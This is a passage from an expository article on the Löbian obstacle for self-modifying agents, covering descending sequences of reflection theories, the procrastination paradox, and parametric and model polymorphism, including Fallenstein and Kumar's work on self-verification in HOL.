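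4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if the two sequences provably agree, they agree. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

This also shows that every Tₙ is inconsistent. If we remove T₀ and renumber the rest so that T₁ comes first, the shortened sequence still satisfies the definition, which treats every position alike. PA therefore proves that T₀ and T₁ have the same theorems. Since T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, it also proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The same argument applies to every other Tₙ.

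Stiennon gives an even shorter argument. If every theory in a sequence has 0 = 1 as an axiom, each one proves every sentence. Trusting the next theory then means accepting every sentence, so the sequence fits the definition. Since all solutions have the same theorems, the Tₙ must be inconsistent too.

### Trust with a condition attached

Marcello Herreshoff's repair makes the positions differ. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The extra axioms of Tₙ are now

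ψ(n) → ∀x (□_Tₙ₊₁⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)).

If ZF is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by calculation, so Tₙ still trusts Tₙ₊₁ unconditionally. But PA can't prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for all n. The renumbering argument also fails, because the condition in T₁ is about the number 1 and the condition in T₀ is about 0. Albert Visser had already found a sequence of this kind in 1988, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*.

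Jacob Hilton showed that the repaired theories are consistent if ZF is. Most of his argument takes place inside ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it.
2. PA can check that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect. Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
3. For smaller numbers ψ is true. So Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus reflection for PA, Tₙ₋₂ has one more level of reflection, and T₀ has n levels.
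4. ZF proves that every finite level of reflection above PA is sound. T₀ is therefore consistent.

So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, and would then prove its own consistency, which would make ZF inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is T₀, and so are the later theories, since T₀ proves everything they prove.

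However, every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. We can show this by adding Con(ZF) to each theory. A single general argument then proves ψ(n) for every n, so the conditions can be removed. The enlarged theories also trust one another. If Tₙ₊₁ plus Con(ZF) proves φ, then Tₙ₊₁ proves "if ZF is consistent, then φ". Tₙ trusts this conclusion, so Tₙ plus Con(ZF) proves φ. This gives us the simple sequence again, with PA plus Con(ZF) in place of PA, and that sequence is inconsistent. Since adding Con(ZF) to Tₙ leads to a contradiction, Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZF).

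If ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, the theories are therefore consistent but not sound. They prove that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, although no ordinary number does. Suppose somebody at the dam installs a device that searches for a contradiction in ZF and opens the spillway when it finds one. An agent reasoning in T₀ can prove that the device will eventually open the spillway, and may decide that it needn't open it itself.

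### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar failure, called the procrastination paradox, that has nothing to do with set theory. An agent wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day. It reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine. Either way, someone will eventually press the button, so it is fine to wait today. The agent reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

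To justify waiting, the agent must infer from "my successor will have a proof" that what its successor proved is true. The parent at the dam wanted to make the same inference. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't make it, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

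Herreshoff's sequence does bring it back, and so does any other sequence with full trust. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite sequence of theories that extend PA, each of which proves the next one sound. All of these theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. If a program can list the theories, we can prove this by turning the story about the button into a formula:

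1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula P(n), for "the agent presses the button on day n", that is equivalent to "Tₙ does not prove that P(k) holds for some k > n".
2. Reason in Tₙ about the next day. Either P(n + 1) holds, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that P(k) holds for some k > n + 1. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, in the second case there really is such a k. Either way, P(k) holds for some k > n.
3. So Tₙ proves that P(k) holds for some k > n. By the definition of P, this means that P(n) is false.
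4. Steps 2 and 3 work for every ordinary number n, so P is false of all of them. But each Tₙ proves that P holds for some number after n, which is false.

If the theories are consistent, they have models in which the agent does press the button, on a day whose number is nonstandard and comes after every ordinary day.

The same problem arises with truth predicates. In the chains built from towers of truth predicates, each parent needed one more predicate than its successor. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* asks whether an infinite supply of predicates True₀, True₁, True₂, … could remove this limit, if each applied to sentences containing only predicates with higher numbers. The simple version seems inconsistent, because a theory with True₀ could prove that the theory starting at True₁ is sound, and so on, which recreates the simple sequence of theories. The post therefore makes each predicate's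 axioms conditional on ψ(n). A reply changes ψ(n) to "no number up to n codes a contradiction" and gives a version of Hilton's consistency proof, but leaves open how to define "contains only higher predicates" for sentences that quantify over the predicates' numbers.

The repaired theory is still unsound. The argument uses Stephen Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences in which each Yₙ is equivalent to "none of the sentences after Yₙ is true". If Yₙ holds, then Yₙ₊₁ isn't true. But none of the sentences after Yₙ₊₁ is true either, so Yₙ₊₁ holds, and by the truth axioms it is true. This contradiction lets the theory prove that each Yₙ is false. Over the ordinary numbers, however, the sentences can't all be false, because then none of the sentences after Yₙ would be true, which would make Yₙ true.

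### A sequence of sound theories

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a way to keep the endless sequence by asking for less trust. At a workshop in December 2013 they considered theories Sₙ, each of which is PA plus a single axiom,

ψ(n) → Con(Sₙ₊₁),

with ZFC in place of ZF in ψ. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, adapts Hilton's argument to show that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC were inconsistent, some Sₙ would be equivalent to PA, the one before it to PA plus Con(PA), and so on back to S₀. The theories are also sound. Since Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of Sₙ is true, and all its other axioms belong to PA.

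The proof that Herreshoff's theories refute Con(ZF) doesn't work for the theories Sₙ. Suppose we add Con(ZFC) to every Sₙ. The enlarged Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, but to get the simple sequence it would have to prove that Sₙ₊₁ with Con(ZFC) added is consistent. It would then have to prove that Sₙ₊₁ doesn't prove "some number codes a contradiction in ZFC". This doesn't follow from the consistency of Sₙ₊₁, because a consistent theory can prove a false existential statement.

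If Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, it has no false Π1 theorems. PA can prove this, so Sₙ proves uniform reflection for Sₙ₊₁ restricted to Π1 formulas. A parent that reasons in Sₙ can then approve a successor that reasons in Sₙ₊₁, if the goal G is a Π1 sentence and a calculation can check whether the successor does b.

Logicians had found a sequence of sound theories with this property earlier. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered a question of Gaifman's by showing that a computable sequence exists, according to Łełyk and Walsh. They also showed that if the theories are consistent, PA can't prove "for every n, Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent". Suppose it could, and let D be the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent". In PA plus D, we can argue that some Sₙ is consistent. This Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves D. Since Sₙ also contains PA, it follows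 that PA plus D is consistent. PA plus D has therefore proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA proves that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. So although a parent can approve its successor, PA alone can't show that every later agent will be able to do the same.

Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and Sₙ₊₁ doesn't, but the theories lose little strength along the sequence. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly the length of the longest well-orders the theory can prove to be well-orders. This ordinal never increases from one Sₙ to the next, and it can't decrease forever, so it eventually stays the same. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's from the start, but hadn't checked. An agent at S₀ has a reason to move to S₁, even though S₀ proves more, because it can approve a successor at S₁ but not one at S₀, so it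 still can't approve an exact copy of itself.

### Goals that fit and goals that don't

"The water stays low on every future day" is a suitable goal if the laws governing the dam are computable. The same goes for "the AI does not destroy the world before time t, for any t", the kind of example Fallenstein and Soares use.

"Someone presses the button some day" isn't suitable, since no finite amount of checking can refute it. The theories Sₙ can't prove reflection for such sentences, because each Sₙ is PA with a true Π1 axiom. Łełyk and Walsh cite a standard result that adding true Π1 sentences to PA never lets us prove that PA has no false existential theorems. An agent with this goal therefore can't justify waiting just because its successor will have a proof, and if it has no other argument for waiting, it presses the button at once.

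Adding a deadline often turns an unsuitable goal into a suitable one. "The crew answers every flood warning some day" has the wrong form, because a crew that has ignored a warning for any length of time could still answer it tomorrow. "The crew answers every flood warning within an hour" is a Π1 sentence, so it is suitable. "Someone presses the button by day 100" can be settled by calculation.

An agent that maximises utility can also use the sequence if it discounts the future. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that action a brings at time step t. Each step has a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The agent wants to prove that a is at least as good as its fallback action f:

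γ₀u(a, 0) + γ₁u(a, 1) + … ≥ γ₀u(f, 0) + γ₁u(f, 1) + ….

Fallenstein and Soares replace this comparison of infinite sums with infinitely many finite ones. For every t and t′, they require

(the sum for a up to step t) + (all the weight after step t) ≥ (the sum for f up to step t′).

The left-hand side is the most that a could be worth, given the first t steps, because it assumes the highest possible utility from then on. The right-hand side is the least that f could be worth, given the first t′ steps. If a is at least as good as f, every one of these inequalities holds. If a is worse, one fails once t and t′ are large enough. If the utilities, the weights and the total weight are computable fractions, a finite calculation can check each inequality, so the whole statement is a Π1 sentence. "Strictly better" wouldn't have the right form, because a finite calculation can confirm it but can't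 refute it.

Discounting also changes the problem of the button. Suppose the days have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each day has utility 1 if someone has pressed the button by then and 0 otherwise. Pressing it today is worth 1 in total, whereas waiting is worth at most 1/2. If the fallback is to press the button today, the claim that waiting is at least as good fails after two days, because pressing has by then yielded 3/4 and waiting can never yield more than 1/2. A sound theory can't prove the claim, so the agent doesn't wait. But if the fallback is to do nothing forever, which is worth 0, waiting is always at least as good. The agent could then put off pressing the button forever without breaking its rule, which only requires it to do as well as the fallback.

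### How much trust an endless sequence allows

There are forms of reflection between Π1 reflection, which is enough for some goals, and full reflection, which makes the theories unsound. Logicians sort sentences by the alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" in front of a checkable property. A sentence with n blocks is Πₙ if it starts with "for every" and Σₙ if it starts with "there is". A theory is n-consistent if we can add any true Πₙ sentence to it without producing a contradiction. Łełyk and Walsh note that this is the same as proving no false Σₙ sentence, and also the same as proving no false Πₙ₊₁ sentence. So 0-consistency is ordinary consistency, and 1-consistency is the condition that Solovay's theory violates.

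| Each theory is, and proves that the next is | Reflection this gives | Does a computable endless sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Π1 sentences | Yes |
| 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 sentences | Yes |
| 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 sentences | No |

Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved the results in the last two rows. The negative result also follows from the proof about the button. P(k) is the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof in Tₖ of a certain sentence", so "P(k) holds for some k > n" is a Σ2 sentence. The proof needs reflection only for sentences of this form, and it shows that each theory proves a false Σ2 sentence, which a 2-consistent theory can't do.

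This doesn't conflict with Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence. Their theories are sound, and so n-consistent for every n, but each proves only that the next is consistent. To contradict the theorem, each would have to prove that the next is 2-consistent. Visser's theories do prove this about one another, but they aren't even 1-consistent.

The middle row again allows some of the goals that Π1 reflection excluded. If each agent limits its daily search for proofs, whether it presses the button on a given day is computable, so "some agent presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence. An agent that reasons in the sequence of 1-consistent theories can approve a successor that has proved this sentence. The paradox doesn't arise, because the theories prove no false Σ1 sentence. If the first agent waits because it has proved that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent will press it. The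 delays must end on a day when an agent's search finds no proof that waiting is fine.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov asked whether sequences of 2-consistent theories might exist if we allowed sequences that a program can list only with an oracle for the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how a formula τ(n, k) describes the sequence. The formula can describe each theory by its axioms, meaning "k is an axiom of the nth theory", or by a program, meaning "program k lists the axioms of the nth theory". The choice can matter for more complicated sequences, but it doesn't matter for computable ones, because each theory can prove which theory comes next.

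If the theories are described by axioms, there is a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which τ is only a Π1 formula, and the oracle can decide any Π1 formula. If they are described by programs, τ can be a Π2 formula but not a Σ2 formula, so the oracle doesn't help. Both results assume that each theory proves that the next one's description applies to something. Łełyk and Walsh prove similar results for every n above 2.

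This positive answer wouldn't help the parent at the dam. Łełyk and Walsh build their sequence by Visser's method, with a more complicated condition in place of ψ(n). The condition is always true, so each theory amounts to a base theory plus one extra axiom, and a program could list that theory. But the parent has proved only that the theory described by τ is 2-consistent. To trust its successor, it must also prove that this is the theory in the successor's code, which means proving that the condition holds. If every agent in the chain could do this, we would have a computable sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent, but Pakhomov and Walsh showed that no such sequence exists.

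If the agents also reason about arbitrary sets of numbers, even this kind of sequence is impossible. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "for every set X of numbers, X has a certain arithmetical property", as does "this order has no endless descent". In *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, Walsh (2021) considers theories that contain certain axioms about sets of numbers and prove no false Π¹₁ sentence. He shows that there is no infinite sequence of such theories in which each proves that the next has no false Π¹₁ theorems. The result limits how complicated the theories' axioms can be, though any theory with listable axioms qualifies, and it doesn't restrict how we describe the sequence.

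Walsh's proof compares the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals and doesn't use a self-referring sentence. If a theory has no false Π¹₁ theorems, then every order that it proves to be a well-order really is one. So a theory that proves that the next one has no false Π¹₁ theorems can also prove that an order as long as the next theory's ordinal is a well-order, and its own ordinal must be larger. An endless sequence of such theories would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. Pakhomov and Walsh proved an earlier version to explain why the theories that mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by strength. For an agent that reasons about sets, the result means that a chain of sound theories with full reflection has to be finite, like the seven rewrites of the agent that started at T₇.

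Alexander's families of true theories, in which each theory trusts all the lower ones, are compatible with these results even though some of his orders have endless descents. No program can list such a descent, because the theories along it would then prove something false, by the argument about the button. Alexander also showed that endless descents become impossible once the theories can express statements about computable ordinals. This agrees with Walsh's theorem, because a program computes an ordinal only if its order has no endless descent, and saying that it has none is a Π¹₁ statement.

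## Trust that is relative to an unspecified number or a large cardinal

In an endless sequence of theories, a parent and its successor always reason in slightly different ones. Benja Fallenstein found a way for an agent to approve successors that reason in exactly the same theory it does. Both the agent's trust and its goal depend on a number κ, and no axiom fixes its value. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the method parametric polymorphism in their paper on tiling agents. Programmers call code polymorphic if it works unchanged for many values of a parameter, and here the parameter is κ.

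### One theory with an extra constant

The theory, written PA_κ here, adds the symbol κ to the language of PA. Its axioms are those of PA, with induction for formulas that contain κ, and for every formula φ(x) the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (□⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)[κ − 1]).

Here □ means "provable in PA_κ", and φ(x)[κ − 1] is φ(x) with κ − 1 in place of κ. The axioms refer to the theory that contains them, so we need the diagonal lemma to write them down.

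The theory would be useless without the subtraction. Let φ be "κ = 0", and suppose the axiom let us infer φ itself. PA_κ would then prove that if κ > 0 and "κ = 0" is provable, then κ = 0. Since κ is 0 if it isn't above 0, PA_κ would prove "if 'κ = 0' is provable, then κ = 0". By Löb's theorem it would then prove κ = 0, so the reflection axioms would never apply.

With the subtraction, every theorem of PA_κ is true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number:

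1. Let κ stand for 0. The reflection axioms all begin with "if κ > 0", so they hold automatically. The other axioms are those of PA. All the axioms are true, and so are the theorems.
2. Suppose the theorems are all true when κ stands for n, and now let κ stand for n + 1. If PA_κ proves φ(x) for some number x, then by assumption φ(x) is true with n in place of κ. Since κ − 1 is n, the reflection axiom for φ is true.
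3. All the axioms are therefore true when κ stands for n + 1, and so are the theorems.

Now let the agent at the dam reason in PA_κ. On any day, it may do b only if PA_κ proves "if I do b, the water stays low for κ days, counting today". As before, doing nothing keeps the water low from then on. The parent wants to set the gates for today and leave tomorrow's decision to a successor with the same theory and the same rule. It can argue like this:

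1. If κ = 0, the goal covers no days at all, so it holds.
2. Suppose κ > 0. The parent knows today's gate settings and can prove that the water stays low today.
3. Tomorrow the successor either does nothing, which is safe, or does some b. In the second case PA_κ proves "if the successor does b, the water stays low for κ days, counting from tomorrow".
4. Since κ > 0, the reflection axiom applies. If the successor does b, the water stays low for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
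5. Today and the κ − 1 days after it make κ days.

The reflection axiom shortens the period of safety the parent can prove by one day, but the day that passes before the successor acts makes up the difference, so the parent has proved exactly what its rule requires. The successor can repeat the argument the next day, so the agents can keep rewriting themselves without ever weakening their theory. They can also approve exact copies of themselves, which an agent that moves down a list of theories can't do.

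The machine next to the dam has to look for proofs that cover κ + 1 days instead of κ, so that the agent can rely on them without reading them. If it prints "if you close gate 3, the water stays low for κ days", the agent can infer only that the water stays low for κ − 1 days, because no time has passed to make up the difference.

### What the agent doesn't know about κ

Adding the axiom κ = n to PA_κ gives the nth level of reflection above PA. With κ = 0, the reflection axioms have no effect, and the theory proves the same facts about numbers as PA. With κ = 1, the theory has reflection for whatever is provable when κ is 0. An agent that reasons in PA_κ is like an agent at some finite level that doesn't know which level it is on, so it and its successor can use the same description, "some level κ".

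The drawback is a loss of strength, because PA_κ proves no sentence that doesn't mention κ unless PA already proves it. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a PA_κ proof of such a sentence turns each reflection axiom into a conditional with a false antecedent, which PA can prove. In particular, PA_κ can't prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, although the first level of reflection can.

Adding κ > 0 as an axiom would restore that theorem, but then the agent couldn't justify building a successor with the same axiom. If the successor proves a statement using κ > 0, PA_κ proves that statement on the condition that κ > 0. The parent's reflection axiom turns this into a claim with the condition κ − 1 > 0, so the parent needs κ > 1. Its own parent would need κ > 2, and so on, so the designers would again have to choose the number of rewrites in advance.

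The agent also couldn't discover by reasoning that κ > 0. The reflection axiom for 0 = 1 gives "if κ > 0, then PA_κ is consistent". If PA_κ proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. As far as the agent can tell, κ may be 0, and its successor may be reasoning in an inconsistent theory. This doesn't prevent the agent from building the successor, because the agent's goal doesn't cover tomorrow when κ is 0.

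Our soundness proof covers every value of κ, so if the agent proves that the water will stay low for κ days, we know that it will stay low for any number of days, and so always. The agent can't draw this conclusion. In ordinary logic, a theorem about a constant holds for every number if no axiom mentions that constant, but the axioms of PA_κ mention κ. Our proof also uses a notion of truth for all arithmetical sentences, which PA_κ can't define.

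An agent that cares about only κ days still won't accept a plan that floods the valley on day 1,000. Its theorems are also true when κ is 1,001, so it can't prove that such a plan is safe for κ days. A more serious restriction is that designers must be able to divide the agent's goal into days. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button, either today or within the next κ days. The agent has to allow for κ = 0, so it can't justify waiting and must press the button today. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent can't wait even if it has a good reason to. Expected utilities are even harder to handle, because an agent that counts only the utility of the first κ days knows too little about κ to put useful limits on the total.

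We could let κ be an ordinal instead of a number. Subtracting 1 then fails at ω, which has no ordinal immediately before it, and one attempt to extend the method to ordinals failed for this reason. Instead, the axiom has to let the agent infer φ for all ordinals smaller than κ. The soundness proof then works as before, by transfinite induction. Ordinals allow some new goals, such as "do the repair eventually, but you may put off choosing a deadline for a few days". But if each agent has a smaller ordinal than the one before, the chain must still end.

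Another variant gives the agent a black box that it can ask whether κ is greater than a given n. The box always answers yes, and the agent may act on a proof that relies on these answers. The agent's goal then needn't mention κ, and its theory doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next. But the procrastination paradox returns, as it does with Herreshoff's sequence of theories. The exceptions are goals such as keeping the water low, where any failure shows after finitely many days.

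### Harrison's check of HOL Light

PA_κ still takes a weakened form of reflection as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares looked for a version in which the agent can use a standard theory and prove the reflection principle from assumptions about sets. They called it model polymorphism and described it in a technical report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015). The approach builds on earlier attempts to get proof assistants to verify themselves.

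A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs as people write them. HOL4 and HOL Light are proof assistants for higher-order logic, or HOL, in which "for every" can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Every expression in HOL has a type. The basic types are truth values and "individuals", and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. An axiom of infinity makes the type of individuals infinite.

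HOL Light is a large program, but only a kernel of about 400 lines can create theorems. A mistake anywhere else may stop a proof from going through, but it can't produce a false theorem. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to check both that the logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly. He did this in HOL Light itself. By Gödel's second theorem he couldn't hope to prove in HOL that HOL is consistent, so he proved two similar results:

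- HOL with one extra axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

For both, Harrison constructed a model, which assigns a set to every type, and showed that the rules of HOL lead only to formulas that are true in it. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual, so every type is finite and they all fit inside any infinite set. With the axiom, the model must contain an infinite set of individuals, its power set (the set of all its subsets), the power set of that, and so on. Each of these is larger than the one before, and HOL can't prove that any set is large enough to hold them all. The extra axiom provides one by asserting that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and also larger than the power set of any smaller set. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, so Harrison doesn't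 consider the axiom dubious.

In practice, Harrison worried about variable names. Suppose a function ignores its input x, a truth value, and returns a different object that is also called x but has an unspecified type. If we then specify that this object is a truth value too, without renaming either x, the two become the same variable and the function returns its input. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming. Such a bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so even his result about the weaker logic is reassuring.

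A bug in HOL Light could have produced the proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would turn up in this particular proof. One can also export the proof and check it in Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic in a very different way. Harrison's model of the kernel leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it ignores some features of the programming language, including one that he knew could weaken the kernel's protection.

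### A model of the logic inside the logic

A soundness proof of this kind isn't enough for an agent to act on. Suppose the successor has a proof in HOL of "the water stays low". By soundness, the sentence is true in Harrison's model, but there it is about certain sets, which may have nothing to do with the water in the dam. To act on the proof, the parent has to know that the sentence means the same thing inside the model as outside it.

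Fallenstein and Kumar supplied this step in 2015 in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They worked in HOL4, where Kumar and three colleagues had already proved that every provable formula of HOL is true in all models, in a proof that also covered definitions. They distinguish outer HOL, in which they write their own proofs, from inner HOL, the copy of the logic that those proofs are about.

They begin by assuming that some type, μ, is large enough to serve as a universe of sets. More exactly, they assume that its size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. (A cardinal is the size of a set.) A cardinal is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

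- It is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- The power set of any smaller set is still smaller.
- If we take a smaller number of smaller sets and combine them all into one, the result is still smaller.

The set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions, because we can't reach infinity by taking power sets of finite sets or by combining finitely many of them. In the same way, we can't reach a strongly inaccessible cardinal from smaller sets, including infinite ones. Harrison's extra axiom requires only the first two conditions. The third makes a big difference, because an inaccessible cardinal gives a model of all of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

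Fallenstein and Kumar then prove reflection for a sentence φ as follows:

1. A program translates φ into ⌜φ⌝, a formula of inner HOL that outer HOL treats as data.
2. For each type that occurs in φ, they choose a one-to-one copy inside μ. Every number, for example, now has a counterpart among the sets. For truth values and functions, the semantics of HOL dictates which copies to use.
3. They construct a model in which each symbol of inner HOL stands for the copy of what it means outside. They do this by repeating the definitions of outer HOL one at a time. The defining axioms are true outside, so they are also true of the copies.
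4. Starting with the smallest parts of φ and working up to the whole, the program proves that the value of each part in the model is the copy of its value outside. It ends with a proof that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly when φ holds.
5. By the soundness theorem, if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in this model. So φ holds.

The result is a theorem of outer HOL:

If μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, then if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, φ.

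The program can produce such a theorem for any φ that doesn't mention μ, even a false one. When φ is false, the theorem amounts to the claim that ⌜φ⌝ isn't provable. A version for uniform reflection adds "for every number v" in front.

MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper*, reports that the implementation met difficulties nobody had foreseen from the theory. The most important came from type variables, which let one definition cover many types. The same symbol then stands for a different object at each type, and the model must interpret it correctly at every type. Fallenstein and Kumar handle only the finitely many cases that occur in φ, and label the copies so that those of different types never coincide.

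HOL4 has checked nearly all of this, including the soundness theorem, the proof that an inaccessible cardinal provides a universe of sets, and each reflection theorem the program produces. The program that searches for these proofs has about 1,800 lines, but nobody has to trust it, because HOL4's kernel checks every theorem. HOL4 can't check whether there is a type as large as μ, because that is an assumption.

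### From one cardinal to many

The parent reasons in HOL with an inaccessible cardinal, but the theorem lets it trust only proofs in plain HOL. The successor is therefore weaker than the parent, as in the sequence of levels. We can let the successor assume one inaccessible cardinal by choosing φ to be "if ν is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". Here ν must be a different type from μ, because if φ mentions μ, the program produces a theorem that assumes μ is smaller than μ. The parent then has to assume two inaccessible cardinals, one larger than the other. In general, an agent that assumes n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals can trust one that assumes n.

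This is where Fallenstein and Kumar bring in an unspecified number. Let L(t) be the statement that μ is at the top of a chain of t nested inaccessible cardinals. L(0) requires only that the individuals fit inside μ. Consider an operating system that can replace itself with a new version v, and let Safe(t, v) mean that v and the versions that follow it behave safely through t updates. The initial system, v₀, installs v only if it has a proof in HOL of

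for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

The new version may change anything, including the rule for accepting further updates. HOL4 proves this reflection principle:

If HOL proves "for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v)", then for every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

We can now verify v₀:

1. When t is 0, we have to show that v₀ behaves safely as long as it makes no updates. This is an ordinary verification problem.
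2. For t + 1, suppose L(t + 1) holds and v₀ installs some v. It must have had a proof of the required statement about v. By the reflection principle, Safe(t, v) holds.
3. One update led to v, and v is safe through t more. So v₀ is safe through t + 1 updates.

This establishes "for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v₀)", which is the statement v₀ requires of a new version. The system would therefore accept an exact copy of itself. Each update uses up one cardinal, just as each day at the dam used up one unit of κ. The proof of the reflection principle may use a different model of HOL for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

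| | Parametric polymorphism | Model polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's theory | PA with an extra constant κ | Ordinary HOL |
| The unspecified number | κ, a number of levels of reflection | t, a number of nested cardinals |
| The reflection principle | An axiom | A theorem |
| What the agent proves about a successor | It is safe for κ days | It is safe for t updates, if there are t nested cardinals |
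| What we must accept to conclude that it is always safe | The axioms of PA are true, and so are the theorems for every value of κ | There are chains of cardinals of every finite length |

Infinitely many inaccessible cardinals and one more above them all would be enough for the last of these. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the assumption is easy to satisfy in ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal with an enormous number of others below it. Set theorists commonly study Mahlo cardinals, but assuming that one exists is much stronger than assuming that a single inaccessible cardinal exists.

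### Whether the cardinal makes reflection a theorem

Fallenstein and Kumar derive reflection from an assumption about how large certain sets are, not about proofs. HOL4 has checked the steps from that assumption to "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ". By contrast, the designers of an agent that reasons in PA_κ, or at some level above PA, have to write the reflection principle into its axioms.

But the derivation can't reassure anyone who doubts HOL. An inaccessible cardinal gives a model of HOL almost immediately, so the assumption already implies that HOL is consistent. The assumption even implies that ZFC is consistent. The soundness proof for PA also assumed at least as much as it proved, but the gap between assumption and conclusion is much wider here.

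People may still have independent grounds for accepting the assumption. Most mathematicians already accept ZFC, which proves that Harrison's large set exists and therefore that HOL is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge assuming more than HOL needs; they chose inaccessible cardinals because set theorists know them well. Smaller cardinals like Harrison's also seem to be enough for the chain, and ZFC proves that infinitely many of those exist. If so, designers who accept ZFC could trust an unlimited series of agents that reason in HOL without adding any axiom. They would need stronger assumptions only for agents that reason in ZFC itself.

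The agents don't share this trust. An agent that reasons in HOL can prove that its successor is safe for t updates if there are t nested cardinals, but it can't prove that there are any. It acts because its rule is to act on conditional statements of this kind. The designers believe the cardinals exist, so they can see that the rule is good. Adding this belief to the agent's axioms wouldn't help, because the agent would then need even larger cardinals to trust a successor with the same axiom.

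### The plan for a working agent

After the 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Kumar planned to use a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, to build toy agents that reason by model polymorphism inside a HOL proof assistant. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked anonymous experts to assess the paper. One noted that it had no worked example of a program that updates itself. The same reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had defined what a proof in inner HOL is but didn't seem to have written a program inside HOL to check one, which the self-replacing operating system would need.

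Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed and reported that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development first. He said that nobody intended to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves. The aims were to find out whether the theory had problems that only an implementation would reveal, and to encourage people who work on program verification to develop tools for systems that change.

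Another reviewer asked why one shouldn't just add reflection axioms up to some large finite depth. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but doesn't address the underlying problem. He wanted to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when applied to themselves, and wasn't imagining an actual agent for which someone had refused to pick a big enough number. By that standard, model polymorphism is only partly successful, because it removes the need to choose a number but the agent still reasons as if its trust might run out.

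*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports a later interview in which Kumar described the outcome. His team had tried to implement model polymorphism in Botworld, a simulated world simple enough for them to check every detail, and wanted a machine-checked theorem about an agent that goes through several steps of self-reflection. This turned out to be a massive undertaking. Kumar said they had built much of the necessary infrastructure and understood better what the proof and a prototype agent would take. The article doesn't report a finished theorem or a working agent.

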